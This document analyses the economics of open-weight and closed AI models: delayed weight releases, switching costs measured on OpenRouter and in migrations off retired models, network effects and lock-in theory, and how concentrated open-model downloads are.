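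Some motives for releasing open models would also weaken if those models succeeded. A company that leads the market has less need for a free model to build its reputation, and once it sells the best model itself, it no longer gains by making that model cheap. Alibaba could still earn money from cloud services, but so could Amazon and Google by hosting the same weights. NVIDIA's motive is more durable because any widely used model needs chips. However, closed developers are among its largest customers, and it may not want to give away a model that takes their business. A government could keep paying for open models as long as it thought they served the country, but it might also decide that a frontier model was too valuable or dangerous to publish.

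A leading developer could sell a new model for several months and release the weights once a successor was ready. xAI did something similar in August 2025, when it published Grok 2.5 after Grok 4 had come out. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through a gateway before it published the weights. A developer could also keep its largest model private and publish a smaller one, or write a licence that makes large hosts pay a share of their revenue. Such a licence would bring in money but raise the hosts' costs, and so reduce the price advantage that attracts users.

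Delayed release is the most likely outcome, since it preserves most of the income and still brings in outside developers. Today's open developers would then keep releasing open-weight models even if they reached the frontier, but each developer's newest open model would usually be older than the best model it sells.

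## Switching costs: what keeps users with a closed model

In 2025, many users stayed with a closed model even when a cheaper open-weight one scored higher on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, at roughly six times the price of open ones. Switching costs, meaning what a user must spend or risk to move existing work to another model, are part of the reason. But customers may also prefer a closed model for reasons unrelated to the effort of switching, and these probably matter more for simple applications.

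### Cheaper models with higher scores

Nagle and Yue collected each model's daily tokens and prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, using the lowest price any host charged. For quality, they used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They call a closed model "dominated" if an open model available in the same week cost less and scored higher.

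People used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 many times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which was cheaper and scored higher on two tests. Qwen3 scored 75% on the science test GPQA and 52% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 67% and 46% for GPT-4.1. Qwen3 cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while GPT-4.1 cost $2.00. Nagle and Yue also count two other popular models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as dominated.

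They then calculated what users would have paid from June to August if all work on dominated models had moved to a better and cheaper open one. They did this for each of four benchmarks, choosing the replacement in three ways: by highest score, lowest price, or best ratio of score to price. Total spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%.

This definition of a dominated model is weak because it considers one benchmark at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 can count as dominated because an open model answers more science questions, but that matters little to someone who uses Claude to write code. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter widely preferred Anthropic's models for much of 2025.

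Some of the savings also have little to do with openness. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that users of some older closed models could get a better and cheaper model by moving to a newer closed one. Part of the apparent neglect of open models is therefore continued use of old closed models. They also estimate that if open models disappeared and their users had to move to closed models that were at least as good, total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%.

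In a separate test, Nagle and Yue compared the use of open and closed models in July 2025 after adjusting for price and benchmark scores:

log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × (benchmark scores) + c × (open or closed) + error

The estimates of c ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, meaning that open models had 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. The result was not statistically significant in the versions of the equation that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models. The equation also gives every model equal weight, so a large number of obscure open models could account for some of the gap.

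### From OpenRouter to the whole market

Nagle and Yue's best-known figure is $24.8 billion in forgone savings for 2025. To estimate what all customers spent on inference, they started from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They took its estimate for the first half of the year as $8.6 billion, assumed that spending would keep growing exponentially, and arrived at $35.1 billion for the full year. Multiplying this by the median saving of 70.6% gives $24.8 billion. Using two other estimates of the market's size, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, gives a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

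In their calculation, Nagle and Yue assume that the whole market resembles OpenRouter, which handled about $182 million of spending a year. They call this a very strong assumption but think it makes their estimate cautious, since people who choose a gateway are probably more willing than others to try open models. Open models therefore probably have an even smaller share elsewhere, but customers there wouldn't necessarily save the same percentage, because the saving depends on which closed models they use and what they pay. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic earned $2.7 million on OpenRouter and OpenAI only $359,000, a mix that is unlikely to be typical. Large companies also often negotiate discounts, which would reduce what they could save.

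Nagle and Yue's estimate of the market's size may be a bigger problem. Demirer and colleagues cite a Menlo Ventures estimate that spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. These figures seem to be annual rates, not six-month totals. If Nagle and Yue's $8.6 billion is also an annual rate, the market was much smaller than they thought. If growth continued at the same pace, spending for 2025 would be about $9.5 billion, and the forgone savings would be less than $7 billion.

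The estimate also leaves out switching costs, as Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article for MIT's business school. It assumes that prices stay fixed, although closed developers would probably cut theirs if they were losing most of their customers. The $24.8 billion is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate of what customers could have saved.

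### Other reasons to stay

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why users stay with closed models, but their data can't separate the effects of these reasons. One way to identify switching costs is to check which reasons wouldn't affect someone starting a new project, who has nothing to move.

| Reason to use a closed model | Affects new projects? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing prompts, code and tests | No | Compatible interfaces, automated testing |
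| Quality that benchmarks miss | Yes | Better open models |
| Legal protection | Yes | Hosts that accept liability |
| Security and data location | Yes | Trusted local hosts, self-hosting |
| Distrust of Chinese developers | Yes | Good open models from other countries |
| Lack of information | Yes | Independent comparisons |

Quality that benchmarks miss probably helps keep users with closed models. Nagle and Yue relied mainly on public tests, where open-weight models tend to look better than on private ones. Speed matters too. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Kimi K3 produced 33 tokens a second at its release, compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, attributes the heavy use of expensive models to quality or trust. It also notes that developers hesitate to build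 cheap open models deeply into their products if they are not quite reliable.

Companies value legal protection. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, points out that closed developers may offer contractual assurances that a customer can't get with an open model. A manager who picks a famous supplier is also less likely to be blamed if something goes wrong.

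Where a company's data go depends on who hosts the model. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing to Alibaba, but if it uses a host in China, its data go there. Nagle and Yue talked to organisations that misunderstood this and feared that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model would send their queries abroad even if they ran it themselves.

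Other concerns about Chinese models remain even when the host is local. IT Brew, a technology news site, interviewed several software executives in August 2026. Harman Kaur of the cybersecurity company Tanium thought Chinese open-weight models tended to perform better, but she was unsure whether to offer them to customers. Fitz Nowlan of the software tools company SmartBear worried less because he was testing the models for technical tasks that political bias was unlikely to affect.

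Technical switching costs do not seem to be the main obstacle to leaving closed models on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of other developers' models hardly changed. These customers were willing to change models, but they chose another Claude model even though they could have moved to an open one through the same gateway.

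Investors also seem to have thought that the customers of large closed developers were harder to win. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared market prices before and after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shares in Zhipu AI, the parent of Z.ai, fell by 35% and those in MiniMax by 17%, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Taboga thinks customer relationships, bundled products and switching costs give OpenAI and Anthropic more protection. He does not treat the falls as proof, since other news moved prices on the same days and the futures are not directly comparable with shares.

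### What happens when a closed model is retired

Closed developers regularly shut down old models, which forces customers to switch models. These retirements are a useful test because customers face part of the switching cost whether they stay with the same provider or leave. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for code changes that removed retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. Kim found 22,555 changes and matched 5,139 to an official retirement. In a sample of 300, two reviewers agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model, so Kim reweighted the main results.

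The amount of work depended on how the application used the model. The table gives medians for 3,931 commits involving models that had already been shut down. "Retrieval" means the application looks up documents and passes them to the model.

| Application | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 |
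| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning on a new base model, but the figure of 693 lines for them comes from only 62 cases. Among the migrations that the reviewers confirmed, the median was 7 lines for prompt-only applications and between 224 and 411 for the other three groups. The difference between simple and complex applications is therefore solid, but the exact figure for fine-tuning is uncertain.

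Few developers switched providers when they chose a new model. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% replaced the old provider with a different one, and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose application had broken were no more likely to leave their provider than others.

If applications face one model retirement a year and 8% leave their provider each time, just over half would still be with their original provider after eight years. Open-weight models would gain only part of the rest, because some of the applications that left surely went to another closed model.

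The number of lines is only a rough measure of how much work a switch takes. Most of these developers moved to a successor model from the same company, and switching to another company's model could take more code. A six-line change can also require days of testing, or get none. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before.

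Many of these developers don't seem to follow the market closely. Kim estimates that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. In one application, error-handling code hid that the model was gone, and the application identified every dog as a golden retriever. Some applications were not in active use, so not all late changes were emergency repairs. Still, developers who miss the retirement of the model they use are unlikely to be comparing it with the latest open-weight release.

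The study covers only public code and only models that three closed providers retired. It therefore misses companies' private software, developers who switched to an open-weight model before the shutdown to save money, and those who abandoned their application. It also doesn't show how users of open-weight models behave, since they can keep their copy of the weights or look for another host and so never face the same deadline. The 8% figure covers only developers who stayed until they had to move, and customers in general may switch more often.

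### Prompts and tests

The evidence suggests that testing is a bigger part of the work of switching models than rewriting prompts. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a business search tool that turns ordinary questions into database queries, using an average of 33 model calls per question. Its developers had built it on GPT-4-32k and had to move when OpenAI retired that model. With the old prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the company's tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

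The new models sometimes made small but awkward mistakes, such as reading a column called TIMES_LATE, which counted late payments, as a date. GPT-4.1 also mishandled phrases such as "last three months", but more explicit prompts brought it back to 100%. To prepare for switching models again, the team then built a set of 110 test questions from real customer use, though someone still had to check them by hand.

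*Prompt Migration* covers moves within OpenAI's models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, by Casey, Roberts and colleagues at Verint (2026), reports a move from a closed model to an open one. Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month for customer-service staff. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired.

Many candidates failed Verint's internal review, which covered bias, privacy, licences, cost and availability in the regions where its customers keep their data. Eleven models passed. OpenAI's two open-weight models then dropped out because they could not reliably produce the output format the system needed. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble, but adding a few examples to the prompt fixed it.

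Verint's staff graded a sample of answers by hand to measure how often their automatic scoring was wrong, and allowed for those errors when comparing the models. Qwen3-32B answered correctly more often than Claude 3 Haiku, by about 10 percentage points on Verint's own questions and 6 on a public test. Claude 4.5 Haiku did better still, but it cost more and was not available in every region. Verint chose Qwen as its main model, so an open-weight model displaced a closed one. It used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite when customers needed to process files. The old prompt needed little change, and attempts to optimise it for Nova produced no clear improvement.

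Experiments on prompt transfer give mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), applying a prompt optimised for one model to another lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by 1.4% on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 such transfers on chess puzzles, of which 31 improved results and 16 worsened them. These figures compare the transferred prompt with the new model's ordinary performance, not with a prompt optimised for the new model.

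A company can often keep most of its prompts when it switches models, but it can't know this until it has tested them on the new model. Good tests are expensive to build, but a company that already has them, as Verint and Tursio do, can reuse them to evaluate the next open-weight model for much less.

### Firms that use several models

Using several models or providers in the same period is called multihoming. It should make switching easier, because a firm that already sends some work to an open model has set up the account, passed the legal review and learned what the model does badly. Demirer and colleagues found that, among firms using Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% in mid-2025.

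Most firms with several models put over 90% of their use on one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms use the others mostly for experiments. But a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their work, more than a trial would normally need.

The Azure figures can't show whether the same pattern holds between open and closed models, because OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time. A firm would count as multihoming if it used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but not if it used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon.

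If many firms that adopt an open-weight model use it for only a small part of their work, counting adopters will exaggerate how much work has moved. Suppose 40 of 100 equally large firms use one, but 30 of them use it for only 5% of their work and the other 10 use it for all of theirs. The adoption rate is 40%, but open models handle only 11.5% of the work.

### When a switch pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how the cost of moving affects different users. Nagle and Yue give average prices for summer 2025 of $1.86 per million input tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, so moving saves $1.63 per million. Suppose that changing the code and testing the new model costs $4,000. Then

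months to repay = 4,000 / (1.63 × millions of tokens per month)

| Tokens per month | Monthly saving | Time to repay $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $16 | 20 years |
| 100 million | $163 | 25 months |
| 1 billion | $1,630 | 2.5 months |
| 10 billion | $16,300 | About a week |

To recover the cost of switching within a year, a user needs to process at least 205 million tokens a month. Small users have little reason to switch, even at an 87% discount, because a better model will probably come out long before their savings cover the cost. Heavy users should therefore switch first, and open models' share of tokens should rise before their share of customers does.

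The executives who spoke to IT Brew described much the same order. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said open models become an obvious option once a business has a decent amount of traffic and wants to improve its margins. Nowlan's company largely ignored costs for a year and a half while it looked for useful applications, and only then began testing open-weight models. Rajeev Singh, who runs the software company Smartsheet, still preferred frontier models because he wanted to get products to market quickly, but expected to focus more on cost as volume grew.

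The inference holds only if switching costs grow more slowly than use. A large bank may process a billion tokens a month, but if its legal review, testing and staff training cost $100,000, it will take about five years to recover that money. A small company with one simple, heavily used application is a better candidate for switching.

Several other things can change the result for a user with a billion tokens a month:

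- Longer answers and reasoning. If the open model uses three times as many tokens for the same work, the saving falls to $1,170 a month and repayment takes 3.4 months.
- Price cuts. If the closed developer cuts its price by 80%, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, the saving falls to $142 a month and repayment takes 28 months.
- Errors. Suppose each request uses 5,000 tokens, so the user makes 200,000 requests a month. If the open model fails on an extra 0.2% of them and each failure costs $5 of someone's time, the errors cost $2,000 a month, which is more than the user saves.
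- Forced migration. If the closed model is about to disappear and the user must spend $3,000 on tests anyway, leaving costs only $1,000 extra. The move then pays for itself in less than three weeks. Even a user with 100 million tokens a month would recover that $1,000 in about six months.

A company may sensibly refuse a model that is eight times cheaper because, in many applications, tokens cost little compared with the value of the work, and a slight loss of reliability can cancel the saving. The retirement of closed models, however, gives open-weight models a regular opening. Casey and colleagues say that Verint has faced a retirement roughly every 12 months. If a company reconsiders its choice only on those occasions, it will first look at a new open-weight model about six months after release on average, which adds directly to the adoption lag.

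### What lowers the cost of switching, and what raises it

Gateways make the technical part of a switch easy, because the customer only has to edit the model's name. Many hosts of open models also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer without a gateway may only have to change the address and the model's name. An organisation can also have its own programs use one fixed name for whichever model it is running, as the Hong Kong computing service SCRP did.

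Few developers in Kim's data had prepared in this way. About 94% of migrations required changing the program itself because the developer had written the model's name directly into the code. Only 3% of migrations involved an application that already had a layer between its code and the provider. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the change smaller, but the data don't clearly support this. The median migration added 20 lines with a layer and 8 without one, perhaps because developers mostly add layers to complicated applications.

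Making a model easy to access doesn't by itself create demand for it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, had a fair number of hosts but little traffic. The influences on demand listed in the study include the cost of migration and the testing customers have already done on other models.

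Agents can make switching harder even as tokens get cheaper, because they depend on more than the model's text. An agent may search files, run programs or send messages, and providers use different formats for these requests. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, removes some of the work of adapting to each format. But logins and other parts of the product still differ between providers. If a provider also stores the agent's memory and the customer's documents, the customer has to export them before leaving.

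A user who switches hosts in the middle of a long task also loses the cache of the earlier text, so the new host must process all of it from the beginning. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on a laptop with about 65,000 tokens of earlier text. A request took 0.2 seconds with the cache and 48 seconds without it, and the computing cost was 237 times as high without the cache.

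The difference in price to the customer is smaller than the difference in computing cost. At the price Anthropic set in September 2026, sending 500,000 tokens of history to Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.10 if they are cached. Sending them to Kimi K3 for the first time costs $1.50 at its launch price. A user can avoid this charge by finishing the current task on the old model and switching for the next one.

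Contracts can delay a switch that would otherwise save money. If a company has promised to spend $50,000 with a closed provider this year, moving work elsewhere saves nothing until it has met that commitment. A new supplier may also have to go through the same security and legal review as the old one. Buying an open model through a cloud company the customer already uses avoids some of this, because the existing contract may cover it.

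Self-hosting costs the most at the start. A company has to buy or rent hardware, install the serving software, and find people who can keep the system running at night and on weekends. Kaur told IT Brew that companies have many early decisions to make, including which model to use, how to host it, and which tasks to give it first. Regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals may accept these costs because they must keep data on their own systems.

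Once a company has paid for the hardware and staff to run open models, switching costs start to favour those models. Replacing one open-weight model with another often requires little more than new files and new tests, whereas going back to a closed provider would leave expensive equipment idle. The company also decides when to retire a model. A closed developer will therefore find it hard to win back such a customer with a price cut alone.

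## Network effects and increasing returns

A company that leaves a closed model has to spend time and money switching, and it may also lose benefits that come from the model's other customers, such as plug-ins that outside programmers wrote because so many people used the model. This is a network effect: a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A strong network effect could keep people using an inferior model, whether closed or open. Among open models, however, the leaders have been replaced so quickly that the effect looks fairly weak.

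### Products that gain value from their users

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because each new subscriber is one more person to call. Personal computers have an indirect effect because programmers write more software for a type of computer that many people own. AI models mostly have indirect effects. Someone who uses Qwen benefits when a stranger fixes a bug or publishes a compressed version, but not when the stranger asks the model a question.

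In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer's net benefit from a product is

r + v(y) − p

where r is what the product is worth to the customer on its own, y is the expected number of users of this and any compatible product, v(y) is the value of having that many users, and p is the price. Each extra user adds less than the one before, and the addition eventually approaches zero.

Customers have to choose before they know how many others will join, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies sell identical but incompatible products, and everyone expects the first company to get all 120 customers. If a network of that size adds $140 to the product's value for each customer, the first company can charge $120 above its production cost and still leave each customer $20 better off than if they bought the product at cost without a network. The second company would have to sell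 at $20 below cost to compete. If customers had expected the two to share the market, both could have made a profit.

### How an early lead can become permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied how such a market develops when customers arrive one at a time. He had worked out much of the argument in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, two technologies, A and B, improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Half the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice.

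An adopter who prefers B will nevertheless choose A if

A's lead in adopters > (B's initial value − A's initial value) / gain per earlier adopter

Suppose half of adopters value B at 10 and A at 6, the other half value them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A leads by more than 40 adopters, everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. The same happens if B gets that far ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical summary, treats the lead as a random walk between these two barriers. In this example, the lead reaches a barrier after about 1,600 adopters on average. If A gains a lead of 20 by luck, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 75%.

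The winner may be the worse technology in the long run. Suppose everyone initially values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and each adopter raises the value of the one they choose, by 0.1 for A or 0.2 for B. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 28 if they had all chosen it. Arthur thought something similar might have happened with cars. Petrol engines gained a decisive lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He cited later engineering research suggesting that steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it as far.

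Other economists doubt that such mistakes last. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets stay with a choice that people know is wrong and could correct. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), they recall challenging the evidence for lock-in, including the standard example of the QWERTY keyboard.

Two of Arthur's assumptions also don't fit AI models well. People who adopt a model can choose again, and many do within months. The benefit of extra users also probably levels off, and Arthur acknowledged that competing technologies can then share the market. Suppose a network of y users is worth 10,000 × y/(y + 1,000) dollars to each user. A network of 100,000 users is then worth only about 9% more to each user than a network of 10,000. A model family may need enough users to attract good tools, but ten times as many users wouldn't make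 it much better.

### When a better model spreads

Switching costs and network effects together give a simple rule. A user moves to a new model if

quality gain + change in network benefit > switching cost

where the quality gain includes any saving on price. For an invented example, take 101 firms, of which 91 use an old model and 10 use a new one. The new model is worth $5,000 a year more to each firm, and switching costs $2,000. A firm also gains $100 a year for every other firm that uses the same model.

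A firm that switches would share its model with 10 other firms instead of 90, so it would lose $8,000 in network benefits. That loss exceeds the $5,000 quality gain even before the switching cost, so the firm stays with the old model. Yet if all 91 firms switched together, each would be $4,000 better off in the first year. Although the new model is better, it needs 36 users before another firm would gain by switching alone.

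Now suppose the two models work with the same software, so that $80 of each $100 benefit comes from firms using either model and only $20 depends on the particular model. A firm that switches loses $1,600 in network benefits and gains $5,000 in quality. The $3,400 difference exceeds the $2,000 switching cost, so the firm switches, and each later firm has a stronger reason to follow.

If there were no compatible software, the new model's developer could pay firms to switch. The first firm would need $5,000 and each later one $200 less, so about $65,000 would move 26 firms, and the other 65 would follow without payment. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, describe how sellers use introductory offers and price wars to compete for customers who will later find it hard to leave. A closed developer can hope to recover these payments through later prices. An open-weight developer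 has less reason to make them, because other hosts can sell the same model to the customers it attracts.

### What gathers around an open model

Open-weight models attract many additions from outsiders, but some of these are also useful for other models:

| What people make | Does it help users of another open model? |
|---|---|
| LoRA adapters | Rarely, because each one fits a particular base model |
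| Compressed versions | No, but the software that makes and runs them often works with other models |
| Hardware tuning | Often, if the other model has a similar design |
| Tutorials | Mostly, if they cover shared software such as vLLM |
| Fine-tuning data | Usually |
| Research baselines | No, because each result belongs to one model |

The image generator Stable Diffusion is an example of how additions can tie people to one model. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed five years of Hugging Face downloads and found that communities had formed around collections of artistic styles for Stable Diffusion. Two copies of version 1.5, released in 2022, accounted for 3.5% of downloads of models uploaded in the year to August 2025. The copies were presumably re-uploads, and many people may have wanted them because their adapters didn't fit newer models.

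Shared file formats and interfaces extend the network to many models. GGUF, a file format for compressed models, lets the same desktop program run models from different developers. Hosts that accept requests in OpenAI's format let a program written for GPT use Qwen or GLM. In Katz and Shapiro's formula, y then includes the users of all compatible models. If 200 firms use Qwen, 100 use Llama and 100 use DeepSeek, a new model compatible with them starts with a network of 400 firms instead of zero, at least for the tools they share.

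A large layer of intermediaries now maintains these shared tools. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, which repackage other developers' models, together had over 22% of recent downloads. The intermediaries' work makes open models more attractive as a group but also makes each one easier to replace. The effect on closed models is mixed, since a company whose software uses OpenAI's format can switch to an open model and back.

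Katz and Shapiro predict that companies with large networks or good reputations will tend to resist compatibility, while smaller competitors will favor it. Z.ai and Moonshot therefore have good reason to accept OpenAI's format. A leading closed developer has more to gain from keeping features such as an agent's memory in its own format.

### Is Qwen's lead a case of lock-in?

Qwen's large share of new derivatives could come from a network effect or from frequent good releases. The timing of its downloads suggests releases matter. Alibaba published Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads that month, up from 87.5 million in December. They also argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users of open models tend to pick the best one. If so, one family can dominate without a network effect.

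Frequent releases are not enough for fast growth, though. Google released Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Mistral kept releasing models, but neither grew nearly as fast as Qwen. Their models may have been less useful or lacked Qwen's supporting tools.

The replicator equation offers a rough test. With a network effect, the growth advantage s is no longer constant but rises with the model's share p, for example as

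s = s₀ + k(2p − 1)

where s₀ is the advantage from quality and price, and k is the strength of the network effect. If s₀ is 0.10 a month and k is 0.20, a model with a 10% share has an s of −0.06 and shrinks, but above 25% it grows faster and faster.

Qwen's growth slowed instead, with the average s for its share of new derivatives falling from about 0.26 a month between January 2024 and May 2025 to 0.13 between then and February 2026. Its quality advantage may have shrunk over the same period and hidden a network effect, but there is no sign of a strong one in these figures.

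The history of earlier leaders is better evidence. Mistral and then Llama lost their leads in new derivatives, even though Mistral's share had once been over half. In Arthur's model, a technology that has passed the barrier never loses its lead. Mistral and Llama may not have passed it, but if a share of around half isn't enough, the barrier must be very high. OpenAI's GPT-OSS started without an established base of derivatives, yet by spring 2026 OpenAI's few open models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's. OpenAI's reputation probably helped, since people could expect many others to use its model.

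Fast growth has made it easier to overtake a leader. Cumulative downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand tracked rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, so about 83% of them happened in that year. A change in the researchers' filtering may account for some of the increase. Many of that year's downloads probably came from new projects that had no existing model to switch from. If growth slows, existing users will matter more, and a leader like Qwen could become harder to replace.

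So far, Qwen's lead seems to come mainly from frequent releases in many sizes, with some help from a modest network effect. The small but steady shares of Llama and Gemma suggest that an established family loses users gradually, but keeping some users is far from controlling the market.

### How concentrated open models are

Longpre and colleagues measured whether downloads were becoming concentrated in a few models, developers or countries. Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. To limit the influence of automated systems, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

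The study also excluded downloads of models more than a year old from its main measures of recent use. This removes a lot of meaningless traffic, such as vLLM's automated tests, which keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. But it also leaves out people who deliberately stay with an old model, so the study is better at showing which new models become popular than at detecting lock-in.

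Their main measure was the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. A market split 50%, 30% and 20% has an HHI of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, while ten equal competitors have an HHI of 0.10. The researchers also used the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all participants, from 0 when everyone has the same share towards 1 when one has almost everything. The HHI depends mostly on the largest shares, so the two measures can move differently.

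Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads, mostly of small models that classify text and images or help search them. Concentration fell after the release of Stable Diffusion. Individuals could cheaply make their own versions of it and adapters for it, so thousands of people began publishing models. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to over 50%. Companies' share fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025.

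In 2025, concentration began to rise again at all three levels. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of downloads of models from the previous year, and China's share reached 17.1%, against 15.8% for the United States. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which a new technology lets many people in, and downloads later concentrate among the leaders of the next one.

Concentration rose from a low level. The shares of the largest developers in the final year imply an HHI of about 0.05, the same as for 20 equal competitors. The most downloaded model, DeepSeek-R1, had only 2.8% of downloads. The largest "developer" was the repackager lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, so part of the concentration was in distributing models rather than developing them. The study doesn't test whether network effects caused the rise, and the popularity of the new reasoning models could explain it just as well.

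### Do closed models have stronger network effects?

People who expect closed developers to keep their lead often point to usage data. When a programmer accepts or rejects a coding tool's suggestion, the tool's developer can use that choice to train the next model. A better model attracts more users, who provide more data. Jamison and Yu's economic model includes this kind of learning, but they did not measure how much usage data improved any model.

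The claim that this loop keeps competitors out is therefore unproven. Open developers have matched closed models within months, often with far fewer users of their own, which suggests the effect is not very large. Distillation complicates the comparison, because a competitor that trains on a closed model's answers may also benefit from what that model's developer learned from users. Many business customers also don't allow developers to train on their data, so a developer gets less useful data than its number of users suggests.

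There is better evidence that agent tools make customers harder to win over. Applications with agents took more code to migrate in Kim's data, and Mozilla's report showed that tailoring an agent's software to its model can help. But these effects come from switching costs and good engineering, and would exist even if the product had only one customer.

A network effect would require popular agents to attract more plug-ins, and those plug-ins to keep users from leaving. The history of personal computers makes this plausible, but it is still unproven for AI agents. A shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol weakens the effect, since one connection to a company's database can serve agents from several developers.

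Workplace bundles can combine a price advantage with a network effect. If a company gets an AI assistant as part of its office software, the assistant's extra price may be close to zero, which a competitor has to beat. This advantage doesn't depend on how many other companies use the bundle. The network effect comes from colleagues depending on the same assistant. If 50 people keep shared files and instructions in it, one person who switches alone loses access to them. But an employer can move all 50 at once, so this network is easier to overcome than one of unconnected firms. The market prices that Taboga studied can't separate the effect of bundles from that of better models or loyal customers.

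## Whether open models have displaced closed ones: usage in 2025 and 2026

Open-weight models gained share in 2026 despite switching costs and network effects. By late summer they processed most of the tokens on two gateways, OpenRouter and Vercel's. But Vercel's customers still spent most of their money on closed models, and the total amount of work closed models do has probably not fallen. Much of the new open-weight traffic seems to be cheap, high-volume work that nobody was sending to closed models before.

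### Open-weight shares by platform

OpenRouter has the longest record. A chart by Demirer and colleagues shows open models with about 25% of tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. This contradicts their introduction, where they write that the share stayed "consistently below 30%". Nagle and Yue's figure of about 20% for May to September 2025 fits the introduction better. The height of the August peak is therefore uncertain, although Demirer and colleagues also write that open models gained share until August and then lost some of it. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which draws on Mozilla's report, puts the share at nearly a third for late 2025.

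The forum post *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) adds up OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest developers. In its totals, closed models led 60 to 40 in March 2026, and open models led by the same margin in mid-June. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

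Vercel has published a monthly index since May 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives the August figures, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives those for September. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, started a similar index in November. The index covers more than 10,000 organisations that use the company's Unity Gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives the first and last values of the index's open-weight series.

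| Platform | Date | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | January 2025 | About 25% | – | Demirer and colleagues |
| OpenRouter | August 2025 | About 45% | – | Demirer and colleagues |
| OpenRouter | December 2025 | About 25% | – | Demirer and colleagues |
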